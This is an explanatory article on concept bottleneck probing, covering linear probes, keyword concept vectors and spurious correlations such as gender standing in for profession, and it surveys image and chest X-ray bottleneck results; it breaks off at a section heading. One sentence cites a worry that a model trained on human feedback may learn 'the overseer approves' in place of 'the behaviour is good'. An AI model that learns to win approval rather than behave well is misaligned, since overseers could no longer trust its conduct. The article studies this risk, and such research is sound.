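# Probing neural networks with concept vectors built from keywords

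## Linear probes, concept vectors and ambiguous labels

Concept bottleneck probing is a technique for classifying texts or images using a neural network already trained for another purpose. The user lists a few keywords relevant to the task, such as "hospital" and "research". A program measures how similar the network's internal response to a text is to its response to each keyword, and a simple classifier learns to predict the label from only those similarities. Restricting the classifier's input in this way is meant to make it rely on what the user had in mind rather than on accidental patterns in the training data.

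There is little direct evidence about language models. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, as a baseline for their own technique. They adapted the baseline method from earlier work on medical images.

### From a text to a single vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (several hundred in a small model, several thousand in a large one), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer for a given token is an *activation*. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the step as

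new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token position to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. So by the later layers, the activation over the word "she" in a biography depends on both the word itself and much of the text before it.

A biography of eighty tokens yields eighty activations at each layer, whereas a classifier needs one input of fixed size. The usual fix is *mean-pooling*, which averages the activations over the n tokens of the text:

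x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Averaging activations across tokens gives a vector of the same length for short and long texts. A word that occurs once in eighty makes only a small direct contribution to the average, while a pronoun that recurs in every sentence contributes each time. Marks and colleagues pooled activations from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and got slightly worse results when they used the last token alone. They report in one place that the final layer performed slightly worse, and in another that it did no better than chance. Either way, a result from one layer need not hold at the next.

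### The direct linear probe

A *direct linear probe* is a linear classifier that takes the whole vector x as its input. For a task with two classes, the standard version is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The weight vector w has one weight for each number in x, and the bias b is a single number. The function σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The predicted class changes where w · x + b = 0, a flat boundary perpendicular to w.

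Some researchers, including Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, subtract the average activation before fitting the probe. This does not change which boundaries a linear probe can represent, because the bias can absorb the shift. It matters much more for the similarity scores described below.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe to study what the layers of a network contribute. They observed that the classes were easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers.

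High accuracy on texts held back from training shows that a simple formula can read the property off the activation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, with some preprocessing, separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It concludes that the model determines the truth of a statement at an early or middle stage, even when it goes on to produce a wrong answer. The probe alone does not support that conclusion. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use the information a probe extracts, and that the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property (as word frequency does with part of speech). Researchers have devised control tasks and causal tests to narrow down these possibilities. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be present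 in a form that a linear formula cannot read.

### Concepts as directions

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a set of sliders, where each input moves the point some distance along many directions at once, and some of those directions correspond to features that matter for prediction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that concepts correspond to such directions. In the standard example, which comes from word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so the two pairs share a direction that one might call gender.

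A *concept vector* is a direction that represents a concept a person can understand. Researchers usually find one by training a probe. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used 4,374 images to train a linear probe to separate pictures of snakes from other pictures, based on an image network's activations. They took the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary as the snake direction. A *keyword concept vector* is much easier to make because it comes from the activation that the model produces for a single word and requires no labelled examples of the concept.

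To compare a text with a concept vector one needs a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product of the vectors by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

The cosine similarity between a text's vector and a concept vector equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, in a two-dimensional space, "hospital" could have the vector (1, 0) and "university" (0, 1). A text at (4, 3) has length 5, so its similarity to "hospital" is 4/5 = 0.8 and its similarity to "university" is 3/5 = 0.6. A text at (8, 6) is twice as far from the origin but gets the same two scores, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. In a real model, the concept vectors are seldom perpendicular to one another, and there are many more dimensions than keywords.

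Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish two versions of the idea that concepts are directions. In the strong version, every feature that a network uses has a linear direction; in the weak version, some do. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and support for one concept does not carry over to others. Even the word analogy results are fragile. With answers chosen by cosine similarity, GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy questions but less than 30% on a larger set.

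How a researcher defines the concept can matter just as much. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to tell black discs from white ones were 62 to 75% accurate. The same sort of probe reached 99% in a middle layer when it had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

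Concept bottleneck probing requires the activation for the bare word "hospital" to point in roughly the same direction as the averaged activation of a whole text about hospital work, at the layer in use. Success with gender directions or steering in other models makes this plausible, but it still needs to be tested.

### When two signals always agree

Marks and colleagues took their test case from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They built a training set of only male professors and female nurses for the task of predicting profession. Profession is the *intended signal*, and gender is an *unintended signal*, a feature that predicts the training labels but that the user does not want the classifier to use. The training set is an *ambiguous set* because gender and profession always match. To find out what a classifier has learned, one needs a *balanced set*, with equal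 numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Suppose, in keeping with the linear picture, that the activation of a biography is roughly

x ≈ j v + g u + noise

where j is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, g is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, v is the direction for profession and u the direction for gender. Leave out the bias and the noise, and a probe with weight vector w gives the biography the score jα + gβ, where α = w · v and β = w · u. In the ambiguous set j and g are always equal, so the score is j(α + β). The labels constrain the sum and say nothing about its parts. A probe with α = 2 and β = 0 fits the data exactly as well as one with α = 0 and β = 2.

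For a male nurse, j = +1 and g = −1, so the score is α − β, which is +2 for the first probe and −2 for the second. On the balanced set, the first probe is always right and the second is right half the time. In practice, training tends to produce a mixture of the two directions, with more weight on the one that separates the training classes more cleanly. If pronouns fill every sentence and the word "clinic" appears once, that direction may well be gender. The probe that Marks and colleagues trained did rely on gender.

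Adding more biographies of male professors and female nurses would average out some of the noise, but α and β could still trade off just as freely. A held-out test set of the same kind would not reveal the fault either, because both probes score perfectly on it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when many different predictors do equally well on held-out data of the same kind but may behave quite differently in a new setting. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that when cues are perfectly aligned, the problem has no solution without further information about the task to come.

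Statistics alone cannot supply that information. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, defines an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the ambiguous set, gender meets that definition, but so does every mention of a ward or a lecture hall. Gender is the wrong signal because the user does not want it. Marks and colleagues likewise say that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict the labels too poorly.

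### Better labels or a narrower input

The obvious remedy is to find labelled examples where the signals disagree. A few male nurses and female professors in the training data would penalise a probe that relied on gender. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) needs only a handful of such labels. It trains two classifiers to fit the ambiguous data while making different predictions on unlabelled examples from a population where the correlation breaks down, then uses the labels to choose between them.

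But sometimes nobody has such examples. Marks and colleagues mention tasks in which each class's inputs come from a different source, so the source always reveals the class. They also cite a worry that, for advanced language models trained on human feedback, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may predict the reward equally well on every example people can judge.

The other remedy is to keep the labels and restrict the information that reaches the probe. If the classifier's input carried no information about gender, β would have to be zero and the ambiguous labels would be enough. The extra information that the textbook calls for then comes from a person's judgement about which concepts are relevant. One way to apply that judgement is to remove features that look irrelevant, as Marks and colleagues do with their SHIFT technique. A bottleneck instead passes on only the concepts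 that the person has named.

A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model that consists only of scores for named concepts, such as "hospital" or "research". The final prediction depends on the input through those scores and in no other way. Concept bottleneck models began with images and with concepts that people had labelled by hand; concept bottleneck probing replaces the hand labels with similarities to keyword concept vectors. Marks and colleagues proceed in four steps:

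1. They choose twenty keywords, ten from medical work (among them "nurse", "hospital" and "triage") and ten from academic life (among them "professor", "tenure" and "dissertation").
2. For each keyword they take the model's activation over the last token of the word, then subtract the average of the twenty vectors. This subtraction is *mean-centring*, and it yields the keyword concept vectors c₁ to c₂₀.
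3. They mean-pool each biography into a vector x and compute its cosine similarity to each concept vector. The twenty *concept scores* form a new, much shorter vector z.
4. They train a logistic regression on z, with the same ambiguous labels that a direct linear probe would receive.

β can be nonzero even though none of the twenty keywords names a man or a woman. If the model's activation for "nurse" points partly along the gender direction, a biography of a woman will score higher on "nurse" whatever her job.

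## Concept bottleneck models and how similarity replaced concept labels

Marks and colleagues borrowed a technique that image classification researchers developed between 2020 and 2023. At first, people labelled every training image for every concept. Later designs needed only a small separate set of example images. Still later ones needed only the concept's name, because researchers could use a network that compares pictures with phrases. Each change made a bottleneck easier to build but gave the user less assurance that a score measures the concept it is named after.

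### Concepts labelled by people

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea from about 2009, when researchers identified faces and animals by first predicting named attributes. Neural networks that go straight from pixels to the label soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues put the attributes inside a neural network. Each of their training examples has an image, a set of concept labels and a target label. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the image, and another part, f, predicts the target from those concept predictions alone:

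prediction = f(g(image))

To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a term to the training loss that penalises each unit for departing from its concept label. They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- In the *independent* scheme, f learns from the true concept labels while g learns separately to predict them. At test time f receives g's predictions, with errors that it never met in training.
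- In the *sequential* scheme, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In the *joint* scheme, both learn together, and training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. If λ is small, g can distort the concepts in whatever way helps to predict the label.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the approach on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 species of bird in the CUB dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The root-mean-square error, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3, was 0.418 for the joint and sequential schemes, 0.435 for the independent scheme and 0.441 for an unrestricted network. The sequential model also matched the unrestricted one with about a quarter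 of the data. On the birds, the unrestricted network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%.

The bird result was partly helped by how the researchers cleaned the concept labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. This removes noise, but it also gives every bird of a species the same labels, which makes it easier to predict species from concepts than it would be with labels for individual birds.

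Koh and colleagues also used linear probes to read the same concepts from an ordinary network, which is closer to what later methods do. The probes had concept labels to learn from, unlike keyword concept vectors, but they still got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee concepts, the probes' error was 0.68 and the bottleneck models' was 0.53. So a network may represent concepts less clearly if it wasn't trained on them.

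To test for reliance on unintended signals, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds at test time. The unrestricted network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% wrong. Their explanation is that many species share each attribute, so "black wing" appears against many backgrounds and the network cannot easily confuse it with any one of them.

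That explanation holds only when there are many classes. A network that learned its concepts from the ambiguous biographies could still confuse profession with gender. Concept bottleneck probing avoids this confusion because its concept vectors do not come from the training texts. Koh and colleagues warn against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Correcting a concept at test time

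A person who notices a wrong concept prediction can overwrite it and let f compute a new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predictions with true labels, one concept at a time. On the knee X-rays, two corrections reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten concepts, the independent scheme performed best, since its f had learned from true labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse, because its concept predictions no longer matched the real concepts well and f could make little use of true values. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, which the researchers could not explain.

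It is less clear how to correct a similarity score. A radiologist can tell whether there is a bone spur, but nobody can supply the true cosine similarity between a biography and "hospital". Koh and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the birds, where f took unbounded scores instead of yes-or-no values. They set a score to its 95th percentile in the training data if the bird had the attribute and to its 5th percentile if it did not. One could do the same with keyword scores, though the choice of how far to move them would be somewhat arbitrary.

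The simulations are optimistic because they assume the expert makes no mistakes. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) observes that corrections to medical images from an unfamiliar source often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve accuracy.

### Concept vectors added to a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, left an existing network unchanged and built the bottleneck on top of it. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations. They used the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector, usually called a *concept activation vector*. The example images could come from a different dataset, so the task's own training images didn't need concept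 labels.

Their concept score is the projection of the activation x onto the concept vector cᵢ:

zᵢ = (x · cᵢ) / |cᵢ|²

This equals the cosine similarity multiplied by |x| / |cᵢ|. The length of cᵢ makes little difference because it is fixed for each concept, so the final classifier's weight for that concept can offset it. But the length of x varies between images, so an image with a long activation gets scores of greater magnitude on every concept. Cosine similarity would remove that difference. The only part that needs training on the task is a sparse linear classifier on the scores, with many weights at zero.

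Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a version that needs no example images. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures so that the image encoder and the text encoder give similar vectors to a picture and its caption. The text encoder's vector for "stripes" can therefore serve as the concept vector for stripes. To get a list of concepts, they looked up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that cats have whiskers. Although these concept vectors come from words, the method still relies on networks trained to match images with text.

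The accuracy of these bottlenecks depends heavily on whether the concepts suit the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a bottleneck with 170 general visual concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a direct linear probe. Using 527 concepts from ConceptNet and CLIP's text vectors raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 60.0%. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck reached 58.8%, compared with 61.2% for the original network.

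On one set of skin lesions, a bottleneck with eight concepts told malignant lesions from benign ones nearly as well as the original network. The bottleneck scored 0.947 and the original network 0.963, where the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On a second set, from a different source, the scores were 0.736 and 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original model, which seems generous for the second.

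### Residual connections

If the concepts leave out something that the task needs, a *residual connection* can restore it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the classifier on the concept scores and fix its weights. They then train a linear function of the full activation and add its output:

class score = w · z + b + r · x

Adding the residual raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the direct probe's 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that the concept classifier had got wrong. They also note that deleting the residual afterwards shows what the concepts predict alone.

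However, when the training data is ambiguous, a residual defeats the purpose of the bottleneck. It takes all of x as input, including the gender direction, and learns from the same labels as the concept classifier. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes another version of the residual connection, which joins the activation to the list of concept scores and trains one classifier on both. The paper notes that this weakens the bottleneck constraint.

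The residual also does little for test-time correction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a residual to post-hoc bottlenecks that had responded poorly to corrected concepts. Average accuracy rose slightly, but the models gained no more from each correction than before. This is expected, because correcting z does not change r · x.

### Language models as a source of concepts

Someone still has to choose which concepts to score. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 for the features used to recognise each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They discarded phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images.

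Oikarinen and colleagues then used CLIP, in place of a human labeller, to score the similarity between each image and each concept. They trained a linear projection of another network's activations so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's score for the matching concept. To measure the agreement, they standardised both sets of scores, cubed them and took the cosine similarity. Cubing gives more weight to the images on which the concept is strongest. They dropped any concept whose agreement on held-out images was below 0.45. Finally, they trained a sparse classifier with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

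With this method, the bottleneck could handle ImageNet, a large benchmark with a thousand classes. It reached 72.0% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On the bird photographs it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, without using the human attribute labels. Some of the loss comes from the sparse classifier rather than the concepts. With an equally sparse classifier on its own features, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 74.4% on ImageNet, and on a set of scene photographs it fell below that of the concept model.

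*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to write about 500 sentences for each class and a second language model to split them into short phrases, such as "black-and-white striped fur". The researchers removed class names from the phrases, then used a selection procedure to pick 50 per class, favouring phrases that CLIP associated with few classes and that together covered a variety of features. The concept score is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, so no projection is needed, and only the final linear layer is trained. The weight between a phrase and a class starts out higher if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class.

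Averaged over eleven datasets, the bottleneck reached 63.4% accuracy with one labelled image per class, against 51.7% for a linear probe. Its lead fell to three points with two images per class, and the two methods were about level with four. With the full training sets, the probe led by 87.4% to 85.7%. The average advantage of 1.5 points that Yang and colleagues report for the bottleneck therefore comes entirely from the two smallest training sizes, where information from GPT-3 about a class can make up for missing examples.

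All three methods have results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same CLIP image encoder, so they can be compared. The figures come from each method's own paper, and the concept counts are for CIFAR-100.

| Input to the final classifier | Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation (direct linear probe) | – | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, vectors from labelled images | 170 | 77.7% | 52.0% |
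| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, vectors from CLIP text | 527 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 824 | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | 87.9% | 69.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the methods that use more concepts are more accurate. They differ in other ways too, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern within their own method. With full training data, its accuracy across the eleven datasets rose from 79.0% with one concept per class to 85.7% with fifty. This CLIP encoder represents an image with only about a thousand numbers, so a list of 5,000 scores can preserve all the information in that vector. A bottleneck of that size may be convenient to read but restrict the classifier very little, far less than twenty keywords would. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether projections onto random directions can also support high accuracy.

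Accuracy figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. For the post-hoc bottleneck with labelled concepts on CIFAR-100, Oikarinen and colleagues quote 43.2%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 52.0%. The two groups also took their bird classifier from the same public collection, yet one reports 76.7% for the unrestricted network and the other 61.2%. Differences in how they ran the evaluation may therefore explain at least some of the gap between their bottlenecks on the bird dataset.

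### Accuracy of image bottlenecks since 2025

More recent image bottlenecks come close to the accuracy of unrestricted models but do not always match it. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared several designs at about 30 active concepts per class, using two image encoders. The unrestricted model was the most accurate on every dataset. The older post-hoc design did about as well as an ordinary model with a sparse final layer.

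*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy comparable to that of a linear probe on CLIP across seven datasets. But when naming bird species without any training examples, its model reached only 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Its fixed, general-purpose vocabulary may have lacked the attributes that distinguish similar birds. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a picture in words and classifies the words alone. It cautions against ranking such systems by accuracy, because they use different encoders and concept lists, and some also give the classifier image features.

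*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives better evidence about where the errors arise. It examined a pair of sparrow species using six concepts, including a striped breast and a brown crown. The concepts were sufficient for the task, since a logistic regression given their true values identified all 59 test birds correctly. The weak point was the classifiers that detected the concepts from CLIP's image vectors. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses and equal 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.38 to 0.79.

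CLIP's similarity scores have a related defect. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a given concept. In 40 to 50% of cases, CLIP gave higher scores to the images without the concept. The score may reflect what is typical of the class rather than what is in the image. Similarly, a biography could score high on "triage" because it resembles other nurses' biographies, even if it has nothing to do with triage.

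### Yan and colleagues on chest X-rays

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Marks and colleagues adapted it for text. Both groups wanted to stop a classifier from learning something like a patient's age instead of the disease it was meant to detect.

They got their concepts by asking GPT-4 which visual attributes help to recognise a given disease in a chest X-ray, or to tell several diseases apart. The first answers were wordy, so they changed the prompt to ask for concise radiology descriptors in bullet points. They could also ask the model to pick out the most distinctive ones. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the list included "blunting of costophrenic angles", a loss of the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. The pneumonia experiments used 12 such concepts,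 and some of the other experiments used 28.

To score an image, they used BioViL, a medical counterpart of CLIP. Its image encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the X-ray, and its text encoder produces one vector t for each concept. They take the cosine similarity between t and each regional vector v, and average over the n regions:

s = [cos(v₁, t) + cos(v₂, t) + … + cos(vₙ, t)] / n

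Marks and colleagues reverse the order, averaging the activations first and then taking one cosine similarity. Neither procedure requires training. If the regional vectors all have the same length, the two procedures' scores differ only by a factor shared by every concept in a given image, so the concepts keep their relative scores. If the lengths vary, averaging first gives longer vectors more weight.

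Yan and colleagues rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and train a linear layer with no bias term on them. A concept with a large positive weight counts as evidence for a disease, and one with a negative weight counts as evidence against it.

They built four training sets with strong confounders:

- *NIH-gender*: men with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and women with effusion.
- *NIH-age*: normal X-rays from patients aged 16 or under and abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over.
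- *NIH-agemix*: the same, except that 10% of each class comes from the other age group.
- *Covid-mix*: Covid-19 images from a range of public sources, and images of other pneumonia from one hospital in China. The pneumonia images in the test set come from a different medical system.

The training sets for gender and age are ambiguous in the same way as the biographies, but the test sets for the three NIH tasks reverse the pairing instead of balancing it. In the gender test set, all the women have atelectasis and all the men have effusion. A classifier that relies entirely on the confounder would score 0% on such a test, and guessing would score about 50%.

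| Accuracy on the test set | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network trained end to end | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| Linear probe on BioViL features | 71.6% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 51.1% |
| The same probe with dropout | 70.2% | 19.0% | 28.6% | 49.6% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 77.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.9% | 32.9% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
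| Yan and colleagues | 79.6% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 62.4% |

The linear probe on NIH-age had learned to tell young patients from old ones almost perfectly. Its validation accuracy did not reveal this because the validation images had the same pairing as the training set. Fish and LISA, two methods meant to counter unintended signals, did no better, with 6.0% and 2.3%. The probe also failed when trained on NIH-agemix, although counterexamples made up a tenth of the training data.

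The similarity-based bottleneck was the most accurate on all four sets. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 19 points over raw image features, which is roughly the gap to the probe with dropout (a technique that randomly switches off inputs during training). The gap to the plain probe is 25 points. Most of that gap comes from the two age tasks, where the bottleneck's accuracy of 50.7% and 53.4% is little better than guessing. It no longer relied almost entirely on age, but it was still not good at recognising abnormal X-rays when the patient's age was misleading. The NIH-age test set contains only two of the four combinations of age and diagnosis, so worst-group accuracy over all four could not be above 50.7%.

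The results for the other two bottlenecks suggest that extra trained parts reintroduce the unintended signal. The post-hoc version, which has a residual, scored only 13.7% on NIH-age, and the label-free version, which learns its projection from the confounded images, scored 32.9%. Yan and colleagues argue that residuals and learned projections are unnecessary for medical images and may do harm. These results are consistent with that argument, though the methods differ in several ways.

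On four ordinary datasets, where the training and test images come from the same population, the bottleneck scored within half a point of the linear probe on two and about two points higher on the other two.

### What the X-ray results depend on

The choice of encoder affected accuracy more than the bottleneck did. When Yan and colleagues replaced BioViL with CLIP, a general-purpose model, their method's accuracy on NIH-gender dropped from 79.6% to 35.8%. With MedCLIP, another medical model, it was 42.0%. The plain probe on BioViL, which used no concepts, had reached 71.6%. On Covid-mix, however, CLIP did slightly better than BioViL. With a poorly matched encoder, the bottleneck also reduced accuracy on ordinary data. In one dataset of Covid-19 and other lung images, a linear probe on CLIP features classified 93.0% of the images correctly, while a classifier using CLIP's concept scores classified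 only 71.9% correctly.

The choice and wording of concepts mattered little on ordinary data but a lot when signals conflicted. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4's list with lists from ChatGPT and from radiologists, a list that GPT-4 drew from real radiology reports, and a version of its own list with negated concepts added. On the main NIH dataset, all five scored within a point of one another. On NIH-age, they ranged from 38.5% to 50.7%, with the radiologists' descriptions at 44.8%. A user with only ambiguous data could not tell which list was better. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for irrelevant descriptors, accuracy on the six-class NIH task fell only from 63.3% to 53.0%, so a bottleneck can classify fairly well with concepts that have nothing to do with the disease.

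To keep more detail from the similarity scores, they also tried training a linear layer on each concept's regional scores instead of averaging them over the image. NIH-age accuracy fell to 27.0%, perhaps because the pattern of similarities across the chest contains information about age. A convolutional layer, which detects local patterns, did better than averaging on the two age tasks but much worse on NIH-gender. Averaging did better on the other two tasks and is much simpler, which may be reason enough to prefer it.

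To show that people can understand the classifier, Yan and colleagues asked a radiologist to review ten pneumonia X-rays that it had classified correctly. The radiologist mostly agreed with the concepts behind the predictions, but ten correct cases are a small and favourable sample. In the errors that the researchers examined, the weights looked sensible and the concept scores were wrong. In one example, the classifier labelled a normal X-ray as pneumonia, and lowering its score for "presence of alveolar consolidation" from 0.54 to 0.44 corrected the label. This demonstrates test-time correction, but whoever changed the score already knew the right answer and chose how far to move it.

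The group presented a shorter version at a 2023 workshop as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*. A later project, *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, used the same idea with a bottleneck based on written medical knowledge. It covered shifts between hospitals and between patients of different sex and race.

BioViL and CLIP are useful because their training rewarded a high similarity between an image and a text that describes it. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token, which does not directly reward a match between the activations of a keyword and those of a text, so any such match would have to arise as a by-product. Marks and colleagues therefore used the similarity step from the X-ray method without the training that justified it.

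### Concepts learned first and named afterwards

A list of concepts from a person or a language model can include some that the network does not represent. To avoid this, some researchers derive the concepts from the network's own activations. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's image vectors. An SAE rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained without labels, on a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

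Rao and colleagues name each direction by comparing it with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity. The weights on the named directions are the concept scores, and a sparse linear classifier learns to predict the label from them. In one example, high scores for "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit". The same SAE can be used for many tasks because only the final classifier changes. They trained the SAE on captioned web images, without using the captions, and applied it to ImageNet, CIFAR and a set of scene photographs.

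Some names fit better than others. In a user study, Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a concept and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted. The SAE's concepts did better than single units of the original network, but the images were less consistent when a concept's direction was less similar to its assigned word.

Using SAE outputs instead of raw image features lowers accuracy modestly. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained linear probes on both. In one configuration with CLIP, accuracy was 86.9% with the raw features and 84.9% with the SAE outputs. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead approximates the activation by a sparse combination of concept directions and gives that approximation to the classifier.

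Other methods learn the concepts and the classifier together. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) represents an image by the learned concepts present in it, so a picture of a great white shark might be represented by part of the mouth and the fins. The paper acknowledges that learned concepts may not match the way people see things and can take some effort to interpret. Another risk is that, on ambiguous data, a concept the system learns in order to predict the label may be the confounder.

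*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* treats bottlenecks with chosen concepts and SAEs as two versions of the same geometry. Both supply a set of directions in activation space, and adding those directions together with weights of zero or more forms a cone. They differ in whether the directions come from labelled examples, for instance as the average activation with a concept minus the average without it, or from patterns found in unlabelled activations and named later.

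The order matters when a user wants to exclude an unintended signal such as gender. A list of twenty keywords that omits gender excludes the signal unless the keyword vectors encode it. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well must represent gender wherever the activations do, so a classifier trained on all of its features can still use it. Someone has to inspect the features and remove the unwanted ones, as Marks and colleagues do with SHIFT.

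## Building a concept vector from a keyword

A keyword bottleneck starts with a list of words. For the biographies, Marks and colleagues chose twenty:

- *Medical work:* nurse, healthcare, hospital, patient, medical, clinic, triage, medication, emergency, surgery.
- *Academic life:* professor, academia, research, university, tenure, faculty, dissertation, sabbatical, publication, grant.

If aᵢ is the activation over the last token of keyword i, at the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, mean-centring turns it into the concept vector cᵢ:

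m = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₀) / 20

cᵢ = aᵢ − m

Nothing in this recipe checks that c₃ stands for hospitals, and each step can go wrong in its own way.

### Choosing the words

The list includes both class names, "nurse" and "professor". Marks and colleagues report no comparison with other lists, so it is unclear how much their results depend on this one.

Several of the keywords have more than one meaning. "Patient" is also an adjective, "faculty" can mean an ability, "tenure" can mean a politician's time in office, and "grant" can be a sum of money or a verb. Someone reading the whole list can infer the intended meaning from the neighbouring words, but the model processes each keyword separately. Its activation over "grant" alone probably mixes the meanings in proportions that depend on its training text. In a biography, the words before "grant" usually settle the meaning, and attention can carry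 that information to the token. The keyword vector may therefore be a rather poor match for the word as biographies use it.

A word can also be clear in meaning but relevant to both classes. Some nurses do research, and a professor of medicine may perform surgery. The final classifier can give such words small weights, but it has to learn those weights from the ambiguous set, where all the nurses are women and all the professors are men.

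### One activation per word

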